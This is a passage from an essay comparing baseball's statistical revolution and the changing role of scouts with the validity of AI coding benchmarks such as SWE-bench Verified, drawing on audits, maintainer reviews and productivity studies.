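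Relievers had the most to lose from replacing arbitration panels with wins above replacement (WAR), because they pitch perhaps 65 innings a year and cannot accumulate much of it. FanGraphs' *A Super Two Compensation Update* covers players who reach arbitration a year early. Among those going through it for the first time between 2013 and 2021, relievers got $1.57 million above the minimum salary for each win, compared with $1.08 million for hitters and $1.11 million for starting pitchers. Saves probably account for part of the difference. Using WAR would have corrected one bad incentive, but it would also have cut the pay of the players who had responded to that incentive.

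The two sides settled on something smaller, a bonus pool for the best players not yet eligible for arbitration. By February 2022 the league was offering $15 million a year and the union was asking for $100 million. *MLB's new proposal to MLBPA addresses 4 core economic issues* (2022) describes the league's proposal for a joint committee, with three members from each side, to agree on a version of WAR for dividing the money. FanGraphs and Baseball Reference had both said they were uneasy about their figures deciding pay. The agreement that March put the pool at $50 million. Players who do well in the voting for the main awards receive fixed sums, and the top hundred share the rest according to the joint WAR.

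A pool limits the damage, because revising the formula only moves money between players and no club's budget depends on it. The pool is also only about one per cent of what clubs spend on salaries, which is too small to change how many people play, and there is no good evidence that it has. Twins Daily reported that after the agreement the league still sent out a memo introducing "aWAR", the plain average of the two public versions of WAR, which clubs could cite at arbitration hearings.

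In the 2026 talks on the next agreement, the argument moved to a salary cap, a limit on each club's total payroll. The league's offers would not have changed arbitration hearings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *MLB proposes limiting most free agent contracts to 5 years* (2026) reports that in June the league offered to raise the pool to $65 million in 2027 and $75 million by 2032. Part of the pool would pay a flat $100,000 to any player with less than two years in the majors who completed a full season, regardless of his WAR. The Miami Herald's *MLBPA Makes First CBA Proposal Featuring Major Change* reports the league's complaint that the union's opening proposal would weaken the tax on the highest payrolls and widen the gap between rich and poor clubs. The two sides did not agree, and the league locked the players out on 2 December.

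### Accurate measures and bad objectives

Analysts have a fair reply to much of this. Fast pitches stayed hard to hit after thousands of pitchers had trained for speed, and shifted infielders went on taking singles from certain hitters until the league stopped them. These measures kept working after they became targets, so Goodhart's law in its usual wording does not cover them. Clubs wanted to win and got better at it. If the public disliked the result, the fault lay in the clubs' goal, and the remedy was to change the rules, as the league did in 2023, and leave the statistics alone.

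For the shift and the strikeouts this seems right. The save was a poor measure of relief pitching even before managers began to work to it. Injuries to pitchers are harder to classify, because a club that wants to win also wants its pitchers fit. A pitch model puts a value in runs on two extra miles an hour but leaves out injuries. To include them, the club would need to know the chance that the extra speed will lead to surgery, which no one can estimate well. The club is therefore likely to give more weight to a gain of eight runs than to a risk it can't quantify.

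Among teenagers, Goodhart's law may apply in its original form. A scout who clocked a 17-year-old at 93 miles an hour in 1995 was probably looking at a strong boy who had done little special training and would get faster. The same reading today may come from a boy who has trained for speed since he was 13, has less room to improve and has already strained his elbow. The radar gun is as accurate as ever, but its reading may predict less about the pitcher he will be at 25. Clubs could test this by comparing how well schoolboys' pitch speeds predicted their careers in the drafts of the 1990s and the 2010s.

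For professionals, the league's study suggests changing the rules again so that durability is worth more and short bursts of full effort are worth less. The rules could, for example, encourage clubs to leave their starting pitchers in for longer. A pitcher who has to last six innings cannot throw every ball as hard as he can, so clubs would have a reason to value pitchers who hold something back.

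## 2017 to 2026: scouts dismissed, kept and given other work

By 2017 radar and cameras measured much of what scouts had once estimated by eye, and clubs had reason to ask why they still paid scouts. J. P. Ricciardi, Billy Beane's former assistant, had dismissed many of Toronto's scouts when he took over the club. In a postscript to the paperback of *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis wrote that every enlightened general manager would eventually do as Ricciardi had and "fire a lot of scouts, hire someone comfortable with statistical analysis" and trade players ruthlessly for value. When The Ringer checked this forecast in 2019, only one club had done what Lewis predicted.

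### Counting scouts

Baseball America counts the scouts whom clubs list in their media guides and in its own annual directory. Baseball America's *State Of Scouting* (2021) gives these totals for the thirty clubs:

| | 1999 | 2009 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and assistant directors | 72 | 131 | 173 | 184 |
| Special assistants | 68 | 91 | 143 | 95 |
| Scouts of professionals | 122 | 219 | 329.5 | 278 |
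| Scouts of amateurs | 643 | 623 | 731.5 | 658 |
| International scouts | 71 | 268 | 532 | 541 |
| **Total** | **976** | **1,332** | **1,909** | **1,756** |
| Average per club | 32.5 | 44.4 | 63.6 | 58.5 |

The total number of scouts nearly doubled in the twenty years when clubs came to base their decisions on statistics. About half of the increase came from international scouts, as clubs looked for teenagers in more countries. The number of scouts covering American amateurs, the traditional core of the job, rose by only 14 per cent.

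The Ringer left out directors and their assistants and got lower figures. Axios' *Baseball scouts return after being sidelined by COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) gives them as an average of 41.5 scouts per club in 2009, 51.3 in 2016 and about three more in 2019. Both counts rose, but neither includes pay. Baseball America's *Scouting Staffs Aren’t Disappearing, At Least Yet* warns that a club could replace a veteran with a cheap beginner without changing its headcount. Some clubs may also list part-time scouts with full-time ones.

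Arthur (2025), in *New Front Office Data Shows Teams Are Keeping Scouts*, reported that clubs were keeping their scouts and hiring more staff in other roles. Baseball America counted again in 2026, and Gray (2026), in *The Cincinnati Reds scouting staff is larger than most in MLB*, gives the results. Clubs averaged 68 people, ranging from 39 at Minnesota to 109 at the Yankees. The average excludes Detroit because its guide doesn't list its whole staff.

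That is higher than the 2019 figure of 63.6, but the new count includes front-office people, and clubs assign job titles so differently that some of the rise may come from how jobs are labelled. Clubs probably employ about as many scouts as they did before the pandemic, and certainly far more than when Lewis made his forecast.

### Houston sends its scouts home

Only the Houston Astros, under general manager Jeff Luhnow, followed Lewis. In August 2017 Houston told at least eight scouts that it would not renew their contracts. *Astros make structural changes in scouting* (2017) named four who covered professional players and four who covered amateurs. Luhnow called the change a "reconfiguring" and denied that he was reducing the staff. But by The Ringer's count, Houston went from 52 scouts in 2016 to 18 in 2019, fewer than half as many as any other club. It was also the only club to close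 its professional scouting department.

Houston replaced those scouts with technicians and analysts. The technicians travelled with high-speed cameras, filmed players and sent the video to the club's ballpark, where software extracted details of each player's mechanics and his grip on the ball. Scouting analysts then combined the video with tracking data and statistics. *Astros announce baseball operations promotions* describes two new groups for this work, one covering professional players and one covering amateurs. An analyst could study several players in the time a scout spent driving to see one. The remaining scouts mostly covered American amateurs and foreign players, whom tracking devices often missed, and the club used data to choose many of the players they saw. The club also encouraged scouts to leave their radar guns at home because a machine was already recording the speeds.

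Houston won the World Series in 2017 and 2022 and its league in 2019 and 2021. But it had assembled most of the 2017 team before the dismissals, including the star shortstop Carlos Correa, whom it drafted first overall in 2012. According to Baseball America's *A ‘Concerning’ Future For Traditional MLB Scouting*, that choice rested mainly on scouts who had watched him. The next year Houston again picked first and took the pitcher Mark Appel, and people in baseball believed that data had driven the choice. Appel did not reach the majors until 2022 and pitched only about ten innings there. But Pittsburgh had drafted him eighth a year before Houston did, so Houston's analysts were not alone in liking him. The 2017 title is also doubtful evidence that the dismissals helped because the league found in January 2020 that Houston had used a camera that season to steal catchers' signs. The owner then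 fired Luhnow.

Other clubs hired Houston's people, and some copied its methods. Sig Mejdal went to Baltimore, which by 2021 had dismissed all or nearly all of the scouts who evaluated professional players. Atlanta, which defenders of scouting had once cited as a counterexample to Oakland, had done the same, and it won the World Series that autumn.

Houston then moved partway back toward scouting. After winning the 2022 title, it let its general manager go and replaced him with Dana Brown, a career scouting executive who had run Atlanta's drafts, ESPN reported. The Conversation lists Houston among five clubs that added scouts after 2019, though Houston was starting from only 18.

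Houston's record shows that a club can win for years while sending very few scouts to professional games. It is weaker evidence that scouts add nothing, because Houston kept scouts where it lacked data, and the analysts who replaced the others still watched players on video and judged them.

### Dismissals and money

Seven months after Houston's first dismissals, the league laid off the last five scouts of its Scouting Bureau. The bureau had watched players for all the clubs since the mid-1970s and trained new scouts in a course called Scout School. Dennis Gilbert, who chairs a scouts' charity, estimated that 60 scouts lost their jobs in 2018. Ricciardi, by then working for San Francisco, told Baseball America that he was very concerned about where scouting was going and that clubs would be foolish to lose such people.

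Yet the average club had more scouts in 2019 than in 2016, so clubs were hiring scouts as well as dismissing them. Carl Moesche lost his job at the bureau in 2016, took an online course in baseball analytics, and was scouting for Boston by the end of 2017. He thinks the course helped him get the job. The bureau's former director said that veterans who couldn't show they were comfortable with data had a harder time.

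The large losses came with the pandemic of 2020, which kept crowds out of the ballparks. The Conversation cites a *USA Today* report that clubs laid off about 20 per cent of their scouts that year. Baseball America's count of scouts fell by only 8 per cent between 2019 and 2021. Clubs may have refilled some of the jobs by 2021, or the two publications may have counted different people.

The cuts were also uneven. Seattle and the Los Angeles Angels each had 23 fewer scouts in 2021 than in 2019, the Chicago Cubs had 20 fewer, the Dodgers and San Francisco each had 13 fewer, and Milwaukee and Tampa Bay each had 10 fewer. Those seven clubs account for 112 of the net loss of 153. Four clubs had more scouts than in 2019.

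The number of special assistants, who are often senior scouts, fell by a third, and most of the scouts clubs dismissed were older and better paid. In June 2023, 17 former scouts sued the league for age discrimination. If clubs had concluded that watching players in person was useless, they would have had no reason to prefer young scouts to old ones, so the preference makes more sense as a way to save on salaries. Clubs also had fewer players to watch, because the league had removed 40 minor-league teams and shortened the draft to 20 rounds.

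Front-office officials gave Cooper a somewhat different account in *Teams Cutting MLB Scouts Are Losing Their Hidden Edge*, saying that clubs were mostly moving money from scouting to other departments. A few years earlier, no club had employed specialists in biomechanics, the study of how the body moves. Now every ambitious club wanted them, along with nutritionists, performance staff and expensive equipment for collecting data. Owners asked general managers to slow the rise in costs, so they cut spending on scouts.

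In September 2025 Minnesota dropped four of its five scouts of professional players. *Twins Make Cuts To Scouting Department* (McDonald, 2025) relays a report in The Athletic that the purpose was to cut costs. The club's owners had just failed to sell it, and it reportedly had more than $400 million of debt. One of the four, Ken Compton, had been with the club since 2006, and another, José Marzán, had started there as a coach in 1992. The club also parted with three scouts in Venezuela that month, according to the Star Tribune's *Twins slash most of pro scouting department, dismiss four scouts*. Twins Daily's *The Twins’ Biggest Organizational Weakness Might Be Scouting* (2026) reports that the club's 39 scouting staff in 2026 were the fewest of the 29 clubs in Baseball America's count, while its 27 analysts were close to the league average.

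A rough calculation shows that scouts need to contribute very little to be worth keeping. Suppose four scouts cost $1 million a year, including travel. Clubs have recently paid about $8 million for each extra win they buy from free agents, so the four scouts would pay for themselves if together they found one win every eight years that the club would otherwise have missed. No club could detect a benefit that small in its results, but the salaries appear in every budget. A club short of cash can therefore dismiss scouts without finding out that they were worth their pay.

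### Analysts and scouts in 2026

On 18 November 2026 Zack Scott, a former general manager of the New York Mets, published a count of clubs' analysts, data scientists and engineers, including those who lead them. Hoornstra (2026), in *MLB's least analytically oriented front office is a 'Moneyball' shocker*, reports a total of 881, or about 29 per club. Baseball America's figure for scouting staff is 68 per club, more than twice as many, though some staff may be in both counts.

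The Athletics came last, with 11 analytics staff. Hoornstra thinks that would probably have been the largest analytics staff in baseball in 2002, when Lewis was following the club. The club has since left Oakland and plays in a minor-league park in West Sacramento while it builds a stadium in Las Vegas. Beane, who gave up the daily running of the club in 2015, is a senior adviser. Scott's count leaves out any analysis the Athletics may buy from outside companies. A small budget partly explains the low count, but Milwaukee, in baseball's smallest media market, tied for second.

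Milwaukee also won its first World Series in 2026, beating Tampa Bay. Each club had led its league in wins. According to Sports Illustrated's *The Rays and Brewers Perfected a Blueprint for Beating Baseball's Big Spenders* (2026), Milwaukee's payroll of $146.2 million ranked 19th and Tampa Bay's $95.6 million ranked 28th, making this the first Series since 1991 between two clubs in the bottom half by payroll. Both clubs have a reputation for analysis, but by Baseball America's count they also had large scouting staffs, with Tampa Bay's the fifth largest and Milwaukee's tied for 10th.

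Tampa Bay and Milwaukee had each cut 10 scouts by 2021, as part of the pandemic losses. Tampa Bay still had 15 people scouting professional players that year, and only three clubs had more. Milwaukee merged its scouting departments, so one scout might see a college pitcher, minor leaguers and a Dominican teenager in the same week. Baseball America noted that such mergers often led to dismissals. By 2026 both clubs again ranked high in number of scouts, either because they had hired or because other clubs had cut more.

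A large scouting staff does not necessarily have much influence. In early 2025 Baseball America (2025) published an anonymous survey of 27 scouts. Of the 26 who named the clubs they considered least friendly to scouts, 12 included Milwaukee and one included Tampa Bay. One respondent praised Tampa Bay as a club that doesn't cut scouting, although it did so in 2020.

The best clubs may well combine scouts with analysts, but the 2026 Series is not enough to show it. Atlanta won in 2021 and Houston in 2022 with hardly any scouts of professionals. Texas, which had added scouts, won in 2023, and the Dodgers, whom 21 of the 26 scouts called friendly, won in 2024 and 2025. A short series between good teams depends heavily on luck, and these clubs differed in many ways besides their scouting.

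Credit is hard to assign even for a single player. Milwaukee traded the pitcher Freddy Peralta to the Mets before the 2026 season, and he struggled there. Tampa Bay then acquired him for little and changed his delivery and his choice of pitches, and he pitched brilliantly. An analyst, a scout or a coach could have seen what was wrong, and outsiders can't tell from the trade which of them did.

### What scouts still do

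Scouts are most useful to a club where it has no measurements. In 2019 radar recorded pitches and batted balls in nearly every minor-league park and at 54 of the largest college programmes, but at only two high schools. Clubs have therefore moved scouts to schools, foreign countries and the practice fields where the youngest professionals play. A club that once sent 15 scouts to every level might now send 10 to the lower minor leagues and have them follow the upper levels on video.

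San Diego's acquisition of Fernando Tatis Jr. in 2016 is the example scouts like to give. Tatis had not yet played an official game for the Chicago White Sox, who had signed him in the Dominican Republic, so he had no professional statistics at all. Four San Diego scouts watched him on practice fields in Arizona and recommended that the club ask for him in a trade. He was in the majors by 2019. (Baseball America does not mention how many other teenagers the same four recommended.)

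Where clubs do have data, scouts help them choose between players whose data look alike. Keith Law told The Ringer that scouts now "provide more value on the margins". A scout may prefer one of two similar pitchers because that pitcher resembles someone the scout saw fifteen years ago, even if the scout can't explain the resemblance. Such a hunch is useful only if the scout's past hunches have turned out well. As the Reds' files showed, a club can check this only if it keeps the scout's reports.

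Scouts can also find mistakes in a club's models. Cooper's example is the changeup, a slow pitch disguised as a fastball so that the batter swings too early. Models that rate pitches from their speed and movement do badly with changeups because much of a changeup's effect comes from the disguise, which is hard to measure. When scouts and the model keep disagreeing about one kind of pitch, the analysts know where to look for a missing variable.

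Cooper also proposes a quicker way to test scouts than waiting for players' careers to unfold. Each club keeps an estimate of every prospect's value. A scout can predict which players' values will rise or fall over the next year, and the club can then count how often he was right. This tests how well he predicts the club's opinion, which may be wrong. But prompt feedback is one of the conditions that Klein and Kahneman set for trusting an expert, and scouts have seldom had it.

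Judging character is the duty scouts defend most strongly. One scout told Baseball America that "speed dating" is no way to get to know a young player, and many colleges now limit interviews to little more than that. Scouts therefore depend on people they have met over years on the road. A former player who has become a coach, for example, might tell a scout which of his pitchers work hard. Radar can't collect that information. But judgements made from the stands can be unreliable, as when Cincinnati scouts turned against Ben Davis's character after he stopped hitting. A club has better reason to trust a report that cites conversations with people who know the player.

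### Why a scout should grade first

In *How Much Should Scouts Use Data?*, Gerth argues from the analyst's side that a scout adds most to a forecast when he has not yet seen the data the club's model uses. A new source of information improves a model if the source's errors differ from those of the sources already in the model. But a scout who reads the tracking data before he grades a pitcher will tend to make the same errors as the model.

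Suppose a pitcher's slider will turn out to be a 50 on the scouts' scale. The model rates it 56, because it has excellent movement. A scout who has seen no data notices that batters recognise the pitch early, and he grades it 46. The model is usually somewhat more accurate than the scout, so the club gives it a weight of 0.64 and the scout 0.36:

0.64 × 56 + 0.36 × 46 = 52.4

Now suppose the scout sees the model's 56 before he writes his report. He doubts himself, moves three-quarters of the way towards it and writes 53.5. The club's figure becomes

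0.64 × 56 + 0.36 × 53.5 = 55.1

The combined forecast is now about five points too high, up from 2.4, because the club has counted the model's mistake twice, thinking that two sources agree.

The same thing happens on average over many pitchers. If the model is typically wrong by 6 points and the scout by 8, and their errors are unrelated, the club's combined figure is typically wrong by only 4.8. When the scout moves three-quarters of the way towards the model, his own typical error falls from 8 points to 4.9, so he looks much better, but the club's error rises to 5.5.

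The club could recover a scout's original opinion if he always moved the same fraction of the way towards the model's, but people are less consistent. A scout may follow the model closely on a pitcher he saw once and ignore it on one he knows well, and the club cannot tell which he did.

Law described a mild case of this. The high school pitcher Carter Stewart had a curveball with one of the highest spin rates anyone had recorded for an amateur, and in 2018 no scout hesitated to give it a 70. Scouts risked no criticism by giving a high grade that the spin rate supported, but a club that already had the spin rate learned little from their grades.

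Gerth admits that scouts have carried radar guns for decades and that he has no great answer to a friend who asked why spin data should be different. Many scouts told Baseball America that the data helps them ask better questions and notice players they had overlooked, and a scout who can't use it may lose his job. A club can give scouts the data and still get their independent judgement by having each scout file his grades before he opens the data, then write a second set. The model would use the first set, and anyone who wanted the scout's best overall opinion would read the second.

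### What scouts expect

The 27 scouts in Baseball America's survey, most of whom covered amateurs, were more pessimistic about their profession than about their own clubs. Twenty-two thought their club gave their reports at least a reasonable amount of weight. Twelve worried about their jobs, and twelve worried little or not at all. But 18 had little or no confidence in the future of scouting, and only one had a lot.

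Scouts' accounts of how clubs used their reports varied widely. "Area scouts drive the train," one wrote. Another said that the club wanted "the grades for the model, not the words", and a third that the draft simply followed the model's order. Using scouts' grades in a model is close to what Jack Sawyer recommended in 1966, with experts supplying ratings and a formula combining them. Scouts dislike this approach because it takes away their say in the decision. They also object that a grade doesn't explain why a scout disagrees with the model, which analysts need to know to correct it.

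The scouts' views of how well a club treated them did not always match their views of how well it identified talent. Thirteen of 26 called Colorado friendly to scouts, but eight of the 24 who answered the question about the worst clubs at identifying talent named it. Nobody called Baltimore friendly, but seven put it among the best at identifying talent. Several wrote that the worst clubs relied entirely on data or entirely on scouts.

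Some executives think cameras will eventually replace scouts. One told The Ringer in 2019 that clubs still needed scouts to judge a player's methods as well as his results, but that once computers could measure those methods from video, perhaps "you won't need to scout". Cameras already measure some of them, such as swing speed. Each new measurement supplies the model with information that only scouts used to have, and cameras will presumably reach most of the colleges and high schools that matter.

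FanGraphs' *Scouting in the Age of Machines* (2026) suggests that when every club has good data, good scouting can be a competitive advantage. Cooper's reason is that rivals can study the data and work out what a successful club is doing, as they did when catchers began to set up on one knee, but they can't easily copy a scout's judgement. They can hire the scout, though, and most scouts work on contracts of one or two years.

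Clubs may also run short of good scouts before they stop needing them. In Baseball America's 2021 report, a former scout said that scouts learn by watching players at every level, following their development, and checking which of their own judgements were right. A young scout who only gathers information at high schools, while others watch Triple-A on video, doesn't see those teenagers develop into major leaguers. In the winter of 2024–25, at least three large clubs also cut cross-checker jobs, which veterans usually hold and young scouts had hoped to grow into.

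## 2023 to 2026: what AI benchmarks measure and what they miss

AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, much as newspapers once printed batting averages. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose or computer code. Its score on a benchmark is usually the share of the tasks it gets right. Buyers, investors and regulators use these scores to compare models. Bill James wanted to know whether a hitter's batting average predicted how many runs he would produce. The equivalent question for a benchmark is whether a higher score predicts anything people want from a model.

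### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a good example because people have checked it more closely than most benchmarks. Its tasks come from faults that people had already repaired in 12 projects written in the programming language Python. The projects are on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share code. When users of a free program find a fault, they describe it on the project's page, and somebody submits a repair to the code, called a pull request. The project's maintainers review the change and either ask for improvements or merge it into the program.

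In one task, the model has to fix a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that let usernames end in an invisible line break. It gets a description of the fault and the code from before a human repaired it. It gets credit only if its code passes every test in two automated sets, neither of which it sees. The first set contains tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they show whether the fault is gone. The second contains tests that passed both before and after, so they show whether the model has broken something else.

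OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found that some of the tasks were impossible as written. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as a new set named SWE-bench Verified. A model's score is the percentage of those 500 tasks it solves. Whoever runs the benchmark decides which tools the model may use and how long it may work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests many models, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that a change to these conditions in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Comparing scores from different testers therefore requires the same care that baseball analysts take when they adjust a hitter's figures for his ballpark.

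Finally, a company or website ranks the models by score, and models next to each other in the ranking often have similar scores. If a model can solve 80 per cent of all tasks of this kind, its score on a random sample of 500 will typically be off by about 1.8 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500). Comparing two models task by task is more precise than comparing their total scores, but a one-point gap is still weak evidence that one is better.

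### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure, which for SWE-bench Verified is the ability to fix bugs in real software. Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict the outcome people care about.

SWE-bench Verified uses faults that real users reported, which supports its construct validity, but its tests can reject correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three faults but the description mentioned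 only one.

Those flawed tasks number 82, about 16 per cent of the benchmark. An engineer who repaired every fault exactly as described might therefore score no more than 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent by then, so a good part of any further gain would have come from guessing what the tests required.

Testing a benchmark's predictive validity requires comparing its scores with maintainers' decisions on the models' repairs, as baseball analysts compared batting statistics with runs. However good its tasks are, the benchmark alone cannot show whether a model that scores 60 per cent will write a usable repair 60 per cent of the time.

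### What the reviews found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences, with 29 experts reading them. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity), and 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The experts' own judgements were also imperfect, since they agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read.

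The review gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles large numbers.

Another way to check a benchmark is to compare its rankings with those of other benchmarks. Two statistics that both measure a hitter's ability to reach base should rank hitters similarly, and a statistic for throwing should rank them differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. A "knowledge" benchmark and a "reasoning" benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks with the same label did, so the labels hardly distinguish different abilities. Benchmarks of safety qualities such as bias often ranked models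 differently even when they had the same label. Desai and colleagues also estimated what makes two benchmarks rank models alike, and sharing a scoring format had about twice the weight of sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138).

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is a clear example of a safety benchmark that may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ turned out to correlate more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Weak agreement among bias benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly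 made, though, because bias may be several different things.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The leaderboard covered 421 model configurations (one model can appear at several settings) and 12 benchmarks, but only 96 configurations had all 12 scores. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many related scores. One quantity accounted for 74.5 per cent of what the benchmarks had in common. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in that quantity, so the ranking on a leaderboard that mixes old and new models partly reflects when they were released.

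Four of the benchmarks were meant to resemble paid work or the use of software tools. The plain average of a model's other scores explained 77 per cent of the differences between models on these four, and a more elaborate calculation explained 81 per cent. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) similarly found that a model's scores on 35 of 49 benchmarks could be predicted from its other scores to within a typical error of 15 per cent.

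The best formulas for estimating runs also agreed closely with one another, but everyone could check them against the runs. Zhu's test uses only leaderboard data, and a group of tests can agree because they all share the same fault. There is much less evidence from actual use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores were often not reliably useful. These cases are a warning, but they don't show how common failure is, because people are more likely to document surprising failures than ordinary successes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a better design for commonsense tests, which involves checking whether differences between models' scores match differences on practical tasks, and whether the scores add anything to a general measure of ability.

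Single failures can at least show what general tests leave out. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a bereavement discount the airline did not offer. A Canadian court made the airline pay. The chatbot probably ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which had some of the best general benchmark scores of the time, but the airline could not have learned from any such score that this might happen.

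### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has come closest to a proper test. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it found that experienced programmers worked more slowly on their own projects when they used AI, even though the best models at the time were solving 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR suspected that the benchmark's tests set a lower standard than the programmers did.

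METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small check on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the human programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its attempts, one per task, and judged none ready to merge.

Eleven of the 15 attempts had also failed the tests, so that result is less bad for the benchmark than it sounds. The other four passed the tests and then failed the review. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. So the code was unfinished but probably still useful. METR made these estimates itself, without asking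 the maintainers.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

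METR therefore counted a merge rate of 68 per cent as a score of 100 per cent, so a model whose code maintainers would merge on 34 per cent of tasks scored 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' average score was still about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI code that passes the tests.

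The maintainers rejected much of the code for poor quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, but they rejected some because it didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The rejections also showed differences between models with similar benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests with 61 pull requests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with 60, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality.

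The size of the gap is uncertain. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human repairs, which would have raised the 68 per cent and made the models look worse. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the work. METR doesn't think the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would remove many of the objections.

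METR also showed the maintainers 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid repair on only one task. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found far more tests that were too strict. METR's three projects may have better tests than the other nine, or the models' repairs may have had other faults too. If both groups are right, SWE-bench Verified is too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and its single percentage shows neither error.

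This resembles the comparison of PECOTA with Baseball America's scouts, except that there the players' later careers showed which list was better. Here the outcome is the maintainers' opinion, and they rejected almost a third of the human-written code their own projects had once accepted. Their decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody could follow the merged code to see which repairs caused trouble later.

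### Much more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from writing code to publishing a finished program. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active programmer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows programmers' output after they had adopted all three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to those that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

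| What they counted | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the steps that people still do. Somebody has to review the code, fit it together and decide when a program is ready, and more code does little to speed up those steps. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one step and equal weight on both, is

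Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−⅓)

With human effort fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by 17.3 raises output by 26 per cent, and adding more code will not raise it further.

They also found that the number of new applications on four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

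The study did not use benchmark scores, so it can't show whether a particular benchmark is valid. The productivity gains followed the release dates of major models, which suggests that better models help programmers write more code. But a company still can't use a rise in a coding score to predict how much more finished software it will produce. Nobody has worked out what a commit is worth, as Palmer did for a single in runs and wins.

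Another weakness of the comparison is that programmers choose when to adopt AI, perhaps just as they are about to start something big. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking that adopters had not already been speeding up and by running the same calculation on tools without AI. They could not measure software quality directly, and they could see little of companies' internal programs.

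### How scores mislead

Test questions often end up in models' training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its tasks and the human fixes are all on public websites. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the ID of the Django username task and asked for the fix, the model reproduced it down to the line numbers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could reproduce details of other tasks. OpenAI had an interest in dropping the benchmark, which Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, but it published the exchanges, and its findings implicated its own model too.

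OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro, after the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision classified 200 of the tasks as broken, while software engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

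Those figures also cast doubt on the top score of 80.3 per cent, or 587 solved tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some of these had tests so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or already seen a requirement that the description left out.

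Baseball had a mild version of the faulty answer key, because official scorers sometimes made doubtful rulings. It had no equivalent of the leaked questions, because nobody can study a game before it happens. A company can raise a model's score on a leaked benchmark without improving the model, which is a standard example of Goodhart's law.

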